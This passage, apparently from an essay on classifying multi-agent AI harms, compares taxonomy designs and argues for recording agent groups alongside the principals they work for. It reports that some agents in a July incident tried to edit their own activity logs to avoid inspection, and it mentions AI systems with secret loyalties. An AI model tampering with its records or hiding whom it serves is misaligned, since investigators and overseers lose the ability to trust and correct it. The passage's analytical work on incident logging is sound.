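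The design is easy to apply to imagined scenarios, where the writer decides what everyone intends. It is harder to apply to a real system that hasn't harmed anyone, because the same group of agents might later be involved in misuse or an accident. A single degree of coordination can't describe a coup, where it matters whether the plotters or their opponents are better organised. It also wouldn't separate a race from the five hospitals, since both would be structural with low coordination.

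**Blocs with their principals.** This design records who each group is supposed to work for. It resembles Arbel and colleagues' proposal to give AI agents both a thin identity, which links each agent to a human, and a thick one, which groups agents by goal. A group's principal can be recorded before anything happens, which is usually not possible for its goals.

Most of the old categories can also be worked out from the record. A harm caused by one bloc is misuse if the bloc's principal wanted it, and an accident, perhaps a negligent one, if not. A harm that arises between blocs is structural if no principal could have prevented it alone. The taxonomy would still have to describe how those blocs affect one another, or it would again fail to distinguish the race from the hospitals.

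A bloc may also need a principal on record for legal reasons. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats collective, legal and moral agency as separate dimensions, with the corporation as the standard example of a group that is also an agent in law. A swarm might act as one and still have no legal standing, and a court that knew only which bloc was responsible would then have nobody to hold liable.

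Keeping such records seems feasible when one company runs all the agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools for investigators. The logs would have to be stored where the agents can't edit them. Simon reports that some of the July agents tried to alter their own records because they expected OpenAI to inspect them, and a small share of the detected attempts succeeded.

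The design works poorly when principals want to stay hidden. A propagandist won't register a swarm, and an AI system with a secret loyalty would appear under the wrong principal's name. A group can also include agents that work for different people, for example when a customer's agent joins a company's own agents. The record would then need to list several principals for one group, and it might not be clear which of them could stop the group.

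For real systems and incidents, recording blocs with their principals seems the best of the three designs, because part of the record stays true when a group changes. All 100 DeepMind agents kept the same principal when they split, and only the list of who was working with whom had to change. For a catalogue of imagined risks, the three categories with an added degree of coordination are probably enough, and much easier to maintain.
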